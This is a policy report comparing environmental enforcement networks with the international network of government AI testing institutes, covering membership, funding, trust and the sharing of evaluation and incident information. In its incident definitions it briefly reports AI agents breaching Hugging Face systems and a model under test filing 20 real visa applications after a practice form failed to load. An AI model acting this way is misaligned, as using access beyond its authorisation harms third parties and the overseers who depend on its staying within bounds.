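# Informal regulator networks and the sharing of frontier AI incident and evaluation information

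## Regulator networks for the environment and for AI

A regulator network is a group of officials from several countries' agencies who cooperate directly and regularly, without a treaty that creates or binds the group. Environmental enforcement officials have worked this way since about 1990. They train one another's inspectors, compare how they apply their laws and help with cross-border cases, such as illegal waste shipments. Since November 2024, a group of government bodies that test advanced AI models has cooperated in a similar way.

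Regulators have much the same reason to cooperate on AI as on the environment, because AI models cross borders as pollution does. A small number of companies develop the most capable models, known as frontier models, and people almost everywhere use them. What one government learns about a dangerous capability or an accident can help many others. Whether that information reaches them depends on who belongs to the network and what those officials are allowed to share, and its value then depends on what the recipients have the legal power to do.

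### How a network differs from a treaty body

Agencies take part in a regulator network because it helps them with their own work. Unlike a treaty body, a network has no signed and ratified agreement setting out what each member must do, so an agency that stops attending breaks no law. In *A New World Order*, the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter (2004) argued that a growing share of international cooperation takes this form. In the book's conclusion, she describes the older model, in which unitary states negotiate formal agreements and implement them from the top down, with great emphasis on verification and enforcement. In a network, the officials who will have to apply a solution at home help work it out from the start.

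Slaughter distinguishes networks by what they do. Information networks collect experience and share it through training courses, surveys of national practice or codes of best practice. Enforcement networks are those in which officials help one another apply existing laws. Harmonisation networks bring their members' rules and standards closer together. Slaughter concedes that these activities overlap considerably in practice, so the labels describe tasks better than they describe organisations.

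Nobody in a network can give orders, so members influence each other through information, persuasion and habit. Slaughter, borrowing from the political scientist Joseph Nye, calls this soft power. Once officials are convinced, they use the hard power that their domestic law gives them. For Slaughter, this combination is "part of the genius of government networks". It also limits what networks can do, because members can carry out together only what each has the authority to do at home.

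Governments often choose a network because they cannot get a treaty. Slaughter's example is competition law. The United States disagreed with important trading partners about how strict antitrust policy should be and had much to lose in multilateral negotiations, so it pushed for cooperation among agencies instead. Pierre-Hugues Verdier's *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* describes the same pattern in banking and securities, though Verdier doubts that networks work well when their members' interests conflict.

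Kal Raustiala, another legal scholar, studied networks among securities, antitrust and environmental regulators in 2002, and Slaughter builds on his results. Raustiala found that rules and practices spread through networks from stronger regulators to weaker ones, which he called regulatory export. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission signed memoranda of understanding with foreign counterparts and trained hundreds of their staff in what one regulator called the "regulatory gospel" of US securities law. If a foreign authority lacked the legal power to do its part, the Commission generally asked it to obtain legislation, so an informal network could lead to binding law in a member's own country. Raustiala also found that networks help weak agencies build the capacity to comply with international obligations, and argued that the resulting convergence often opens the way to formal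 agreements. On this account, networks supplement treaties rather than replace them.

Raustiala argues that how far members converge on one model depends on how dominant a single agency is. The Securities and Exchange Commission dominated its field. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered foreign regulators more than 20 courses, but its approach faced more competition because it had well-established European counterparts. The evidence for these claims is illustrative. Slaughter acknowledges that the number and variety of networks make systematic proof impossible, and that she generalises in her book from clusters of examples.

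### Two environmental networks

The International Network for Environmental Compliance and Enforcement (INECE) is the global network. Dutch officials sought technical help from the US EPA in the mid-1980s. The two countries' agencies later founded the network and, in the early 1990s, organised conferences that scores of foreign regulators attended. Slaughter dates the founding to 1997, but the Basel Convention's *Fact Sheet* on the network, from September 2012, gives 1989. By September 2012, INECE had more than 4,000 participants from 120 countries, drawn from government agencies, international organisations and non-governmental organisations. New participants had only to send a notice of interest. INECE trains officials in the principles of enforcement, in carrying out inspections and in measuring their own performance. It also convenes smaller groups on particular problems, such as seaport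 security and environmental prosecution.

The European Union Network for the Implementation and Enforcement of Environmental Law (IMPEL) has a narrower membership, made up of environmental authorities. According to IMPEL, it started in 1992 as an informal network and became a non-profit association under Belgian law in 2008. It has 59 members from 38 countries, including every EU member state and others such as Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. Most of its work is done through projects in which officials exchange experience, collaborate on enforcement across borders and carry out peer reviews. In a peer review, officials from other countries visit an authority and assess its working methods. IMPEL makes no law, but a 2001 EU recommendation on minimum criteria for environmental inspections and the EU's 2013 environment action programme both mention it. In Slaughter's terms, INECE is mainly an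 information network, while IMPEL is closer to an enforcement network, partly because so many of its members apply the same EU legislation.

### The AI institutes' network

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, whether its name refers to safety, security or standards. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, when the UK hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and Japan followed in February 2024. Their resources were very unequal from the start. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the British institute had about £100 million in funding until 2030, while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff.

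The plan for a network dates from the AI Seoul Summit of 21 May 2024, where the leaders of ten countries and the European Union declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" (UK government, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024). The steps they had in mind included working together on evaluations (structured tests of AI models) and sharing information, "as appropriate", about models' capabilities, limitations and risks.

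The institutes launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are the European Union, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya became a member although it had not joined in the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy had joined in the statement but did not become members in their own right.

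In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. The members planned to share the most relevant results of their research, and their work on testing "may include" joint exercises and sharing results from domestic evaluations. They also planned to make information and technical tools accessible to countries in other regions. However, the members only "plan" or "intend" to act, and the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" qualify all four priorities, so an institute could keep every result to itself without breaching the statement.

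A year later the members met in San Diego and changed the name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December 2025, presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and announced the UK's new role as Network Coordinator. The ten members stayed the same. The trade news service MLex, in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), drew attention to the removal of "safety" from the name.

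The network's publications since then fit its new name. In February 2026 it released a list of points its members agreed on about automated evaluations, such as the need for clear objectives and repeatable methods. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that members had yet to settle what information evaluators should share and what they should withhold. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 as they completed their first best-practice document, which is meant for third-party evaluators, the organisations outside both government and the developer that test models. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members chose the testing of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as a focus for their next round of work.

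So far the network's members have mostly harmonised methods and exchanged some information, though there are signs of the regulatory export that Raustiala described. The best-practice document builds on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of the American institute. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the members' preliminary consensus reflects many of the American institute's own efforts. It lists promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence among the aims of taking part. American methods are unlikely to prevail by default, since the UK coordinates the network and has a far better funded institute than the United States had in 2024.

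### What there is to share

Officials, companies and legislators sometimes use the same terms for AI tests and accidents to mean different things, so the main terms need to be defined.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. One example is a set of tasks that measures a model's skill at cyberattacks. US Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, provides for a classified test of this kind.

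A *red-team finding* is a weakness in a model or its safeguards that testers discover by acting as attackers. It may be as simple as a prompt, called a "jailbreak", that gets a model to give instructions it would normally refuse to give. Such findings are awkward to share because anyone who receives them can use them to repeat the attack. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has argued for maximum transparency about evaluations, but even it would withhold insights into jailbreaks, as AISI noted in its report on the Seoul meeting.

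An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorisation. In 2026, for example, AI agents run by OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Each law sets its own threshold for when a company must report an incident. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

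A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a misuse safeguard that fails for a day without anybody exploiting the gap. Real cases can be harder to classify. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing, which was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. The episode counts as an incident because the model acted outside its authorisation. People who look mainly at the outcome might call it a near miss, or not even that, since it is debatable how serious the harm could have become. If two countries pool their reports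 without first agreeing on how to classify such cases, they will not be able to compare their figures.

*Pre-deployment access* is permission for an outside evaluator to test a model before its release. Under Executive Order 14409, the US government asks developers of certain models to voluntarily make them available for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

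Any of this information may be subject to *originator control*, which means that whoever supplied it decides who else may see it. If a developer gives the British institute a test result on those terms, the institute needs the developer's permission before sending the result to Tokyo.

### Incidents in the network's mandate

The members' governments considered incidents at the beginning. The Seoul statement of May 2024 includes "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" among possible steps, alongside sharing information about models. The mission statement six months later contained no reference to incidents, and neither did the December 2025 announcement of the new name. The plans from the July 2026 Seoul meeting concern only evaluation methods.

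Incidents had already disappeared while the network was still called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, so the later removal of "safety" from the name does not explain their absence. The renaming did narrow the mandate in another way. The 2024 mission statement covered risks and how to reduce them, which could later have included monitoring incidents. Such monitoring fits less easily into a programme for the science of measurement.

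Governments have since taken up incidents elsewhere. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for reporting AI failures and near misses across borders (EconoTimes, *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*, 2026). On 9 November nine governments, including France and the United Kingdom, and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government. The signatories recognise that the AI institutes' network can help make evaluation methods and results more comparable. In a separate passage on incidents, they see value in sharing timely information about serious cases and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they assign the network no role.

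Only four of the network's ten members signed: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, did not sign. The network therefore currently has a mandate for evaluations but not for incidents, and an institute that wants to pass on an incident report needs authority from another source.

### Legal power at home

Slaughter's account assumes that officials return from meetings to agencies with their own powers. This is generally true of environmental inspectorates. An inspector can usually enter a site, take samples and demand records, and the authority can order changes or start proceedings that can end in a fine. The site's operator has no say in whether the inspection happens.

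Most AI institutes, by contrast, test models by agreement with the developers. Araujo and colleagues describe the lack of regulatory powers as a defining trait of the British, American and Japanese institutes, and contrast them with the EU AI Office, which regulates the AI market across the European Union. The table follows their survey and describes the position in October 2024. It covers seven of the ten members and uses newer names for some of the bodies. For Canada, France and Singapore, the survey covers the institutes' activities but not whether they have regulatory powers, so the entries for those countries are less certain.

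| Member | Body | Regulatory powers over AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office | Yes |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | No |
| United States | US Center | No |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | No |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | None listed; carries out evaluations |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | None listed; carries out research and evaluations |
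| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | None listed; carries out research |
| Australia, Kenya, Republic of Korea | – | Outside the survey |

The difference became visible in the autumn of 2026, when the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after a run of incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports these questions and an open letter asking EU leaders to ensure that stronger measures under the EU's AI Act follow, from evaluations up to fines and the removal of a model from the market. A company can answer the Commission slowly or badly, but it knows that such measures may follow.

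The US Center cannot make a comparable threat. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by November 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its role as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. Its access to models depends on agreements with the companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the US Center announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and that its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in renegotiated form. The agreements cover tests before public release, so the US Center has access to unreleased models despite lacking legal powers,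 but only as long as both sides want the arrangement to continue.

An institute without a statutory role is also more exposed to pressure from its own government. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials had asked the US Center's staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026), another version of the story, adds that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Partners abroad who used to read its results now have to request them.

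AI institutes' dependence on developers probably matters most for information sharing. An institute that annoys a developer by passing a finding to a colleague abroad may not get access to the developer's next model, whereas an inspector who annoys a factory's owner in the same way can still inspect the factory the following year.

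## Choosing members, a secretariat and a routine that builds trust

Officials who cannot give one another orders depend on trust, and the design of their network affects how easily it develops. The founders have to decide who may join, who runs the secretariat, who pays and what members do together. The founders of INECE and IMPEL chose differently on almost every point, and both networks have existed long enough for the results to be visible.

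### Who may join

INECE's founders admitted almost anyone who works on environmental compliance, including non-governmental organisations, so the network grew to thousands of participants. According to the Basel Convention's fact sheet, it is steered by an Executive Planning Committee of up to 30 people, which agrees the goals and work programme and approves publications. The committee's members represent different regions and include people from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the World Bank and non-governmental organisations. Membership of the network has since become more structured. The Environmental Law Institute, now the secretariat, describes individual and institutional memberships that give exclusive access to materials and training in *International Network for Environmental Compliance and Enforcement*. Regional networks from Asia, Australasia and Latin America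 also belong.

IMPEL started with a much narrower group. *Networked environmental governance in the European Union* (Twena, 2012) traces it to a UNEP meeting in Paris in 1989, where senior regulators from European Community countries found they all had trouble implementing Community environmental law. Some people wanted a stronger remedy, such as a European inspectorate or an "inspectorate of inspectorates" that would audit the national ones. The European Parliament and the environment commissioner liked the idea, but governments were unwilling to give up enforcement powers. An informal network was the option most governments could accept.

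Representatives of all twelve member states met in Chester in 1992. They limited membership at first to agencies that controlled pollution from major industrial facilities, because they thought a network including every local authority would be unmanageable. The European Commission attended only as an observer, since many officials suspected it wanted enforcement powers. By the end of 1993 they trusted it enough to let it co-chair their meetings, and in 1997 it became a full member.

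The narrow membership also had a drawback, because it left out most of the regional and local bodies that apply much of the EU's environmental law. IMPEL itself concluded in 2017 that this had to change for implementation to improve more broadly (quoted in Van Osch, 2022, *Accountability in transgovernmental networks*).

### Who runs the office

In 2012 the Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development, a non-profit in Washington, hosted INECE's secretariat, which later moved to the Environmental Law Institute. A host outside government can employ staff and hold money for a network that is not a legal entity. Members also don't have to choose one government to be in charge.

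IMPEL had no secretariat in its early years. The country that held the EU's rotating presidency organised the meetings, each country appointed a national coordinator, and Germany, the United Kingdom, Denmark and the Netherlands each led a working group. From 1997 the Commission hosted a secretariat of one seconded national official. Since 2009 the secretariat has had its own small office in Brussels, with one and a half full-time posts when van Osch studied it.

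With so little central staff, members do most of the work themselves. They also tend to resist extra layers of management. In 1997 IMPEL placed two steering committees between its project groups and its plenary meeting, but dropped them two years later because the experts had gone back to working in informal clusters. The weakness of a small office is that routine tasks depend on volunteers. One participant told van Osch it was often hard to find anyone to write up a meeting, and a project leader admitted that reports tended to be late because everyone had a regular job to return to.

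### Who pays, and why IMPEL became an association

National administrations paid for most of IMPEL's early work. When the Commission joined in 1997, it began to fund the network directly. Members worried that they would lose control of their agenda, but they wanted secure funding and a chance to influence new legislation.

According to Twena, the arrangement broke down at a plenary meeting in Rome in December 2003. The Commission said a new financial regulation prevented it from giving further direct grants, so IMPEL would have to bid for funding project by project. At the same meeting the Commission proposed two projects of its own, which most member states refused to consider because they did not match IMPEL's priorities. Routine staff rotation then brought in senior Commission officials who were less convinced of the network's value. In December 2005 the Commission suspended IMPEL's 2006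 budget while it reviewed the matter. It eventually released the money, but told members to find other sources from 2007.

An evaluation ordered by the Commission had recommended that IMPEL acquire legal personality, which would allow it to apply to EU funding programmes. Members registered it as an association in May 2008. They adopted statutes, elected a board and, more controversially, introduced small membership fees. IMPEL became a formal association because it needed money, and its members took on no new duty to share information or join projects. IMPEL's *Statutes* (2024) still call the association a continuation of the informal network of 1992, and IMPEL lists its informal character among the things members value most.

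One of van Osch's interviewees estimated that the Commission still provides about two-thirds of the funding. However, a 2009 memorandum excludes it from managing the network. The members therefore gained control over their work without finding a new main funder.

INECE has avoided a comparable crisis by staying modest and drawing on several funders. In 2012 its key supporters were still the Dutch and US agencies that had founded it, with help from UNEP, the World Bank, the European Commission and a few governments. Today it relies on its members' contributions. ELI reports that INECE's most recent series of discussions attracted 161 people from 31 countries. That number and the 4,000 participants of 2012 measure different things, but the contrast is a reminder that signing up to a network takes little effort.

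### What members do together

IMPEL's plenary met twice a year until 2008, and its successor, the General Assembly, meets at least once a year. INECE's global conferences have been further apart. It held one in Cape Town in April 2008 and the next in Whistler, Canada, in June 2011. In both networks, officials do most of their joint work in smaller groups between the large meetings.

In IMPEL's early programme, inspectors visited one another's authorities and gave feedback, and these exchanges later developed into peer reviews. Officials also compared their enforcement methods and wrote manuals together. Van Osch observed two of the network's expert groups, which each met for several days. Participants explained how they worked in their own countries, asked detailed questions about evidence and damages, and watched local inspectors at work. In a discussion of illegal hunting, they used the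 Latin names of birds when they did not know the English ones.

Some agencies lack the money or staff to take part in this way. Agencies usually pay for their own officials' travel and always give up staff time. One interviewee saw a clear difference in capacity between countries and said north-western Europe was overrepresented. Officials who attend regularly and speak good English are more likely to lead projects, and can steer them towards their own agency's interests. Rules on travel costs can therefore affect who has influence as much as membership rules do.

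Joint work can also fail to change anything. One official spent two and a half years on a guidance document and considered the effort a loss, because nobody had arranged for countries to use the result. The General Assembly mentioned it briefly, and its use then depended on a delegate taking it to the right person at home.

### What the research says about trust

Much of the evidence on trust between enforcement officials is testimony. Allan Duncan, one of IMPEL's founders, recalled in 2000 that members of the first working groups quickly became friendly and learned a great deal in a short time. He also thought good personal relationships had dispelled the early suspicion of the Commission. Twena, who quotes these recollections, compared IMPEL with an EU climate programme in case studies based on interviews and documents. Across the two cases, people's thinking changed most when they met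 repeatedly and when the subject was less political. This supports Duncan's account, but an interview study cannot show how much of the effect was due to the meetings, because officials who already got on well may have kept coming.

Grant Pink, an Australian specialist in environmental enforcement, has studied the agencies more broadly. For Pink (2017), *Environmental regulation, enforcement and policing*, a doctoral thesis, he collected questionnaires and interviews from experienced practitioners and senior officials in nine countries. He found that agencies were networking more and more, while enforcement within and between governments was also becoming more fragmented. In Pink (2023), *Environmental Regulatory Networks*, a talk to auditors, he distinguished four levels of working together:

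- *Networking* means exchanging information for mutual benefit.
- *Coordinating* means that partners also alter their activities for a common purpose.
- *Cooperating* adds the sharing of resources.
- *Collaborating* includes all of these, and each partner also helps to strengthen the other's capacity.

Pink argued that networks can be highly effective but take work and trust. The levels are useful definitions, but they come from professional experience and do not prove that officials move from one level to the next.

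The best measurements come from a related group, the network of heads of Europe's environmental protection agencies. Soares (2024), in *Learning in European Administrative Networks*, surveyed its 35 members in late 2021, and about 86 per cent replied. Each respondent named the agencies it contacted most for information, for best practices and for advice. Soares used a statistical model of networks to estimate what made a link between two agencies more likely.

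Political differences between governments made their agencies less likely to exchange best practices and advice, which are more demanding to share than plain information. Soares rated each government on a scale from favouring strong environmental protection to prioritising economic growth. For each additional point of difference between two governments, the odds that their agencies exchanged best practices fell by 19 per cent, and the odds that they exchanged advice fell by 27 per cent. In the same model, a three-point gap would lower these odds by about 47 and 61 per cent. The exchange of plain information did not follow this pattern.

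Agencies were also more likely to be in contact if they had a partner in common, although the evidence for this was weaker for advice than for information. A shared partner can vouch for the quality of what an unfamiliar agency offers. The length of an agency's membership had no detectable effect on any of the three kinds of exchange, so belonging to a network for many years does not seem to create working relationships by itself.

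Soares measured contacts, but people may seek advice for reasons other than trust. A single survey also cannot show whether similar views led to the contact. The network map places Greece and Poland at the edge, but neither agency answered the survey, so the map includes only the links to them that other agencies reported.

Members' views of a network can differ from what the contact data show. *Differentiated or integrated*, another analysis of the same group of agencies, describes the network as fragmented and clustered around key members, although several participants called it valuable. Soares, Martinsen and Schrama (2025), in *The Perceived Impact of European Administrative Networks*, likewise found that members of an EU labour inspectors' committee rated it very important. Such praise is evidence of satisfaction, but it should not replace a record of who contacts whom.

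Trust has been easier to study between regulators and the people they deal with outside government. *State environmental regulators* analyses a survey of more than 1,200 US officials and links trust to cooperative behaviour, shared information, respect, perceived motives and a willingness to ask for help early. The same factors may well apply between officials of different countries, but the survey did not test that.

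### The same choices for the AI institutes

The AI institutes' network looks more like the early IMPEL than like INECE. Its members are nine governments and the EU, and its meetings have moved between hosts, in cities including San Francisco and Seoul. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), published just before the first meeting, described the network as a gathering of separate bodies rather than an entity in its own right. It had no secretariat, no joint budget and no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. The British and American institutes did most of the organising, with support from other US departments, and their governments paid for it.

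Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a more definite structure. Countries with established institutes would be voting core members. Countries whose work was at an early stage would be associates, and companies, universities and international organisations could take part in particular projects as observers. A small secretariat would have permanent places for the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and one to three rotating places. Permanent working groups would handle continuing priorities, and temporary ones would each produce a specific result and then close. Joint funding would support the secretariat and help poorer members take part.

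IMPEL's history especially supports the last proposal. The British institute had far more money than the American one even at the start, and countries with smaller institutes will find it even harder to send staff abroad. If each member pays its own way, the best-funded institutes will probably lead most projects, just as countries that can spare staff often take the lead in IMPEL. A common travel fund would be a cheap remedy.

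*Safer together*, by The Future Society (2024), compares three models for a secretariat. A rotating secretariat shares influence but can lose its institutional memory at each handover. A permanent office in one country provides continuity, though other members may suspect the host of favouring its own priorities. An international organisation such as the OECD would bring legitimacy and regular funding, but its procedures would be slower and it might give less attention to frontier AI.

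The network moved closer to the second model in 2025, when it made the United Kingdom its coordinator. This suits the present membership, because the British institute has the staff to keep work going between meetings. It also makes the network vulnerable to a change of budget or policy in London. IMPEL survived the loss of its main grant partly because member agencies had always run the projects themselves. The AI institutes could protect themselves in the same way by having several members lead working groups and keep the records.

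They also need relationships between pairs of institutes. *Safer together* lists joint tests, regular dialogue and staff exchanges among the forms this can take. Judging by evidence from environmental enforcement, working together on a shared task probably builds more trust than a plenary meeting. Secondments take up scarce staff time, however. One of van Osch's interviewees said that agencies could not spare people for two or three weeks, and a small AI institute may have only one specialist in a given field.

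Staff turnover threatens these relationships. IMPEL's dealings with the Commission worsened after officials changed posts, and the US Center still had no permanent leader in November 2026. An institute can reduce the risk by giving each partner at least two contacts, one of them a technical specialist whose job is less likely to change when the government does.

### A small group or a wide one, and the case of China

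A small group can meet often, and its members can learn whom to rely on. A large group spreads good practice further and has a better claim to speak for countries that use AI without developing it. Soares' results suggest that plain information can pass between agencies whose governments disagree, while advice depends more on common ground. It therefore makes sense to include many countries in work on definitions and test standards, but to share sensitive findings only in smaller groups. Countries without an institute could also take part through a regional body, as EU members already do.

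China is the hardest membership decision. Adan and colleagues point out that it is important in frontier AI, has shown it is willing to discuss safety and has institutions that do similar work to AI institutes elsewhere. The Shanghai AI Lab has developed a widely used evaluation platform, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, part of a government ministry, also tests models. Dangerous capabilities could emerge in Chinese models as well as American ones, and a network without China may have no good way to hear about those in Chinese models. Its members may also develop standards that Chinese developers ignore.

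The case against admitting China is that members would share less. Evaluation results can reveal how to use a model for cyberattacks, and techniques for testing a model can help others build a stronger one. The US government has worried about Chinese misuse of AI, and NIST presents the network partly as a way to counter authoritarian influence. If American officials held back in front of Chinese colleagues, the other members would lose information too. AI companies might also become less willing to give the institutes access to their models.

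Adan and colleagues suggest intermediate options, such as making China an associate member without a vote or admitting particular Chinese researchers and institutions as observers. The British hosts of the 2023 Bletchley summit did something similar when they invited Chinese officials to some sessions but not others. IMPEL's gradual admission of the Commission shows that such an arrangement can reduce suspicion. The comparison is limited because the Commission and IMPEL's members wanted the same laws to work, whereas China and the United States are strategic rivals.

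Full Chinese membership would probably do more harm than good at present. The case is stronger for inviting Chinese technical institutions to temporary projects on low-risk subjects, such as a common definition of an incident. If the cooperation went badly, it would end with the project. Even this would need American consent in practice, since losing the US Center would hurt the network more than a Chinese observer could help it. Washington and Beijing can exchange urgent warnings directly, without waiting for an agreement on membership.

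Companies know most about their own models, but the institutes are supposed to assess those models independently. Adan and colleagues would admit companies as observers to some working groups but keep them out of discussions about the network's priorities. They also advise against giving the whole network pre-deployment access to models, partly because some members may have weaker cybersecurity.

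### Signs that trust is growing or failing

An organiser can easily repeat Soares' survey every year by asking each institute which others it contacted for information, for methods and for advice. Trust is probably growing if more institutes seek advice from each other, especially from those whose governments take a different view of AI. If nearly all of them name the same one or two institutes, the rest have not yet built relationships with each other. Attendance figures and satisfaction scores are much weaker evidence of trust, since people can enjoy a meeting without telling each other anything important.

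Pink's four levels suggest also asking whether an institute has changed a planned test after hearing about a partner's experience, lent a specialist, shared equipment, or shown colleagues a method that failed. These actions take effort or involve some risk, so they are better evidence of trust than another joint statement.

Organisers can also assess how mature their network is, using the tool in *Environmental Enforcement Networks and the Network Evaluation Matrix* (Pink and Lehane, 2013), which looks at members, finances, governance, support and results. In a fragile network, most members are passive and money arrives irregularly from a few sources. In a well-established one, many members lead projects and most of them benefit. A poor score can explain why members have had little chance to learn to trust one another with sensitive material, although members of a network that scores well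 may still lack that trust.

Warning signs from IMPEL's experience include late reports, guidance that nobody uses, and a main funder proposing projects that members do not want. Quick agreement in a plenary meeting is harder to interpret. IMPEL's General Assembly usually approves the annual work programme with little debate, and one of van Osch's interviewees explained that the experts had settled their differences beforehand. In another network, little debate could mean that members no longer care enough to argue, so the organiser has to find out whether the discussion took place elsewhere.

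The departure of a key official is a good test of whether trust has spread from two individuals to their institutes. It has if the successor can call a foreign colleague within a few weeks and get a frank answer. If the calls stop, the organiser should bring the successor into a joint project before the partner institute finds someone else to work with.

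## How environmental enforcers pass on confidential information

Officials who trust one another still need permission to share what they know, and the recipient needs the power to act on it. Both matter in cases of illegal waste shipment, where a suspect container can pass from one authority's jurisdiction to another's within days. Exporters also switch to a neighbouring port when the first one tightens its checks, which inspectors call port hopping. Inspectors have little chance of stopping this unless they tell one another what they have found.

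Two groups have done much of the joint work. INECE's members created the Seaport Environmental Security Network at their Cape Town conference in April 2008. According to the Basel Convention's fact sheet, officials from the Netherlands, the United States and a third country chair it, and anyone who monitors hazardous waste shipments can join by e-mail. IMPEL has had a group of waste shipment officials since 1992, and they have run joint inspections since 2003.

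### One trailer, from Bremen to Antwerp and back

In early June 2010, during INECE's first joint inspection campaign, inspectors in the German port of Bremen opened a trailer bound for Cotonou in Benin. They found 13 refrigerators containing CFCs, coolants that damage the ozone layer, and ordered the exporter to dispose of them legally in Bremen. The trailer then turned up in Antwerp with more such refrigerators inside. Heiss, Ruessink and colleagues describe the case briefly in *International Hazardous Waste Inspection Project at Seaports*, and other cases help show the steps their account leaves out.

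Inspectors first have to choose which of thousands of loads to check. They use export declarations, which customs services hold, and what they know about the companies. *IMPEL-TFS Seaport Project II* (Nijssen and Kraan, 2006) describes an inspection at Zeebrugge in January 2006, when Belgian officials sent lorries through a mobile scanner and recognised one haulier from the scrap trade. Its container held roughly scrapped engines mixed with oil, rubber and plastic, but the customs document listed only aluminium scrap. At this stage the information stays inside one country and moves under national law, but even that can be difficult. Spain joined the same project but carried out no inspections, because its environmental officials could not organise them with customs and police. Customs services also tend to keep their full risk profiles to themselves, since an exporter who knows what triggers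 a check can avoid it.

Belgian authorities then warned Bremen's port police that the trailer was in Antwerp and contained refrigerators. Such a warning can be very short, because it only needs to identify the vehicle and give its location, contents and origin. Bremen already had a record of the 13 refrigerators and the disposal order. When officials there compared the warning with that record, they suspected that the exporter had deliberately loaded more refrigerators. Antwerp's finding alone could have looked like an ordinary paperwork mistake.

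Officials in these projects mostly used everyday channels. Hong Kong's environmental department contacted its counterparts by e-mail, post, telephone and fax, and IMPEL's inspectors relied on telephone and e-mail. The Belgian officials had a legal basis for their warning, because the EU's 2006 regulation on waste shipments required member states to cooperate in preventing and detecting illegal ones. Countries outside the EU had to follow their own disclosure rules. INECE avoided a dispute about those rules by letting each country decide what to share and how, and participants recommended informal contact only for non-sensitive information. An inspector could therefore mention a container number on the telephone but would withhold an informant's name and the rest of the investigation file.

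Somebody should then check the destination. Heiss and colleagues mention no enquiry in Benin about the trailer, but they describe officials at a European airport who stopped used cartridges bound for West Africa and asked the authorities there for their opinion. Those authorities refused the shipment. An inspector making such an enquiry wants to know whether the importing country treats the goods as waste, and whether the receiving plant exists and has a permit. The inspector can often ask this without naming the exporter or explaining the suspicion.

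A case in Dublin shows how hard it can be to get an answer. Irish officials stopped a load of plastic bound for Hong Kong because its papers did not give a final destination. They discovered that a chain of brokers was selling it on to China, and got details of a supposed recovery facility in Hong Kong where workers sorted waste by hand. They demanded either a Chinese pre-shipment inspection or proof that the Hong Kong facility was authorised. The broker was an English company outside Irish jurisdiction, and it complied only after much discussion.

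Physical inspections produce the most detailed information. In another case from the 2010 campaign, Belgian inspectors blocked a container of used goods on its way from Bremen to Ghana because some of its televisions were waste. At Belgium's request, customs officers in Bremen took the container back and supervised the unloading, with police present. An expert examined nearly 300 televisions and found more than 100 broken or damaged. The sender disposed of those in Bremen and shipped the rest to Ghana. An authority normally keeps its inspectors' photographs and test results, under its national inspection powers, and sends its partner a summary and a request for action.

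Sending waste back requires more formal communication, because somebody has to accept the load and pay for it. Under the Basel Convention of 1989, the global treaty on hazardous waste, the exporting state has to act when the exporter or producer is at fault. It must make sure that the waste comes back, normally within 30 days of hearing about the case, or that somebody disposes of it safely if a return is impracticable. Hong Kong sent details of each return to the other authorities in advance so they could follow it up. Participants in the 2010 campaign returned 19 illegal shipments to the country of export and in nine cases treated the waste where they found it. Some other loads never went back because the ministries involved disagreed.

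### From a lead to evidence

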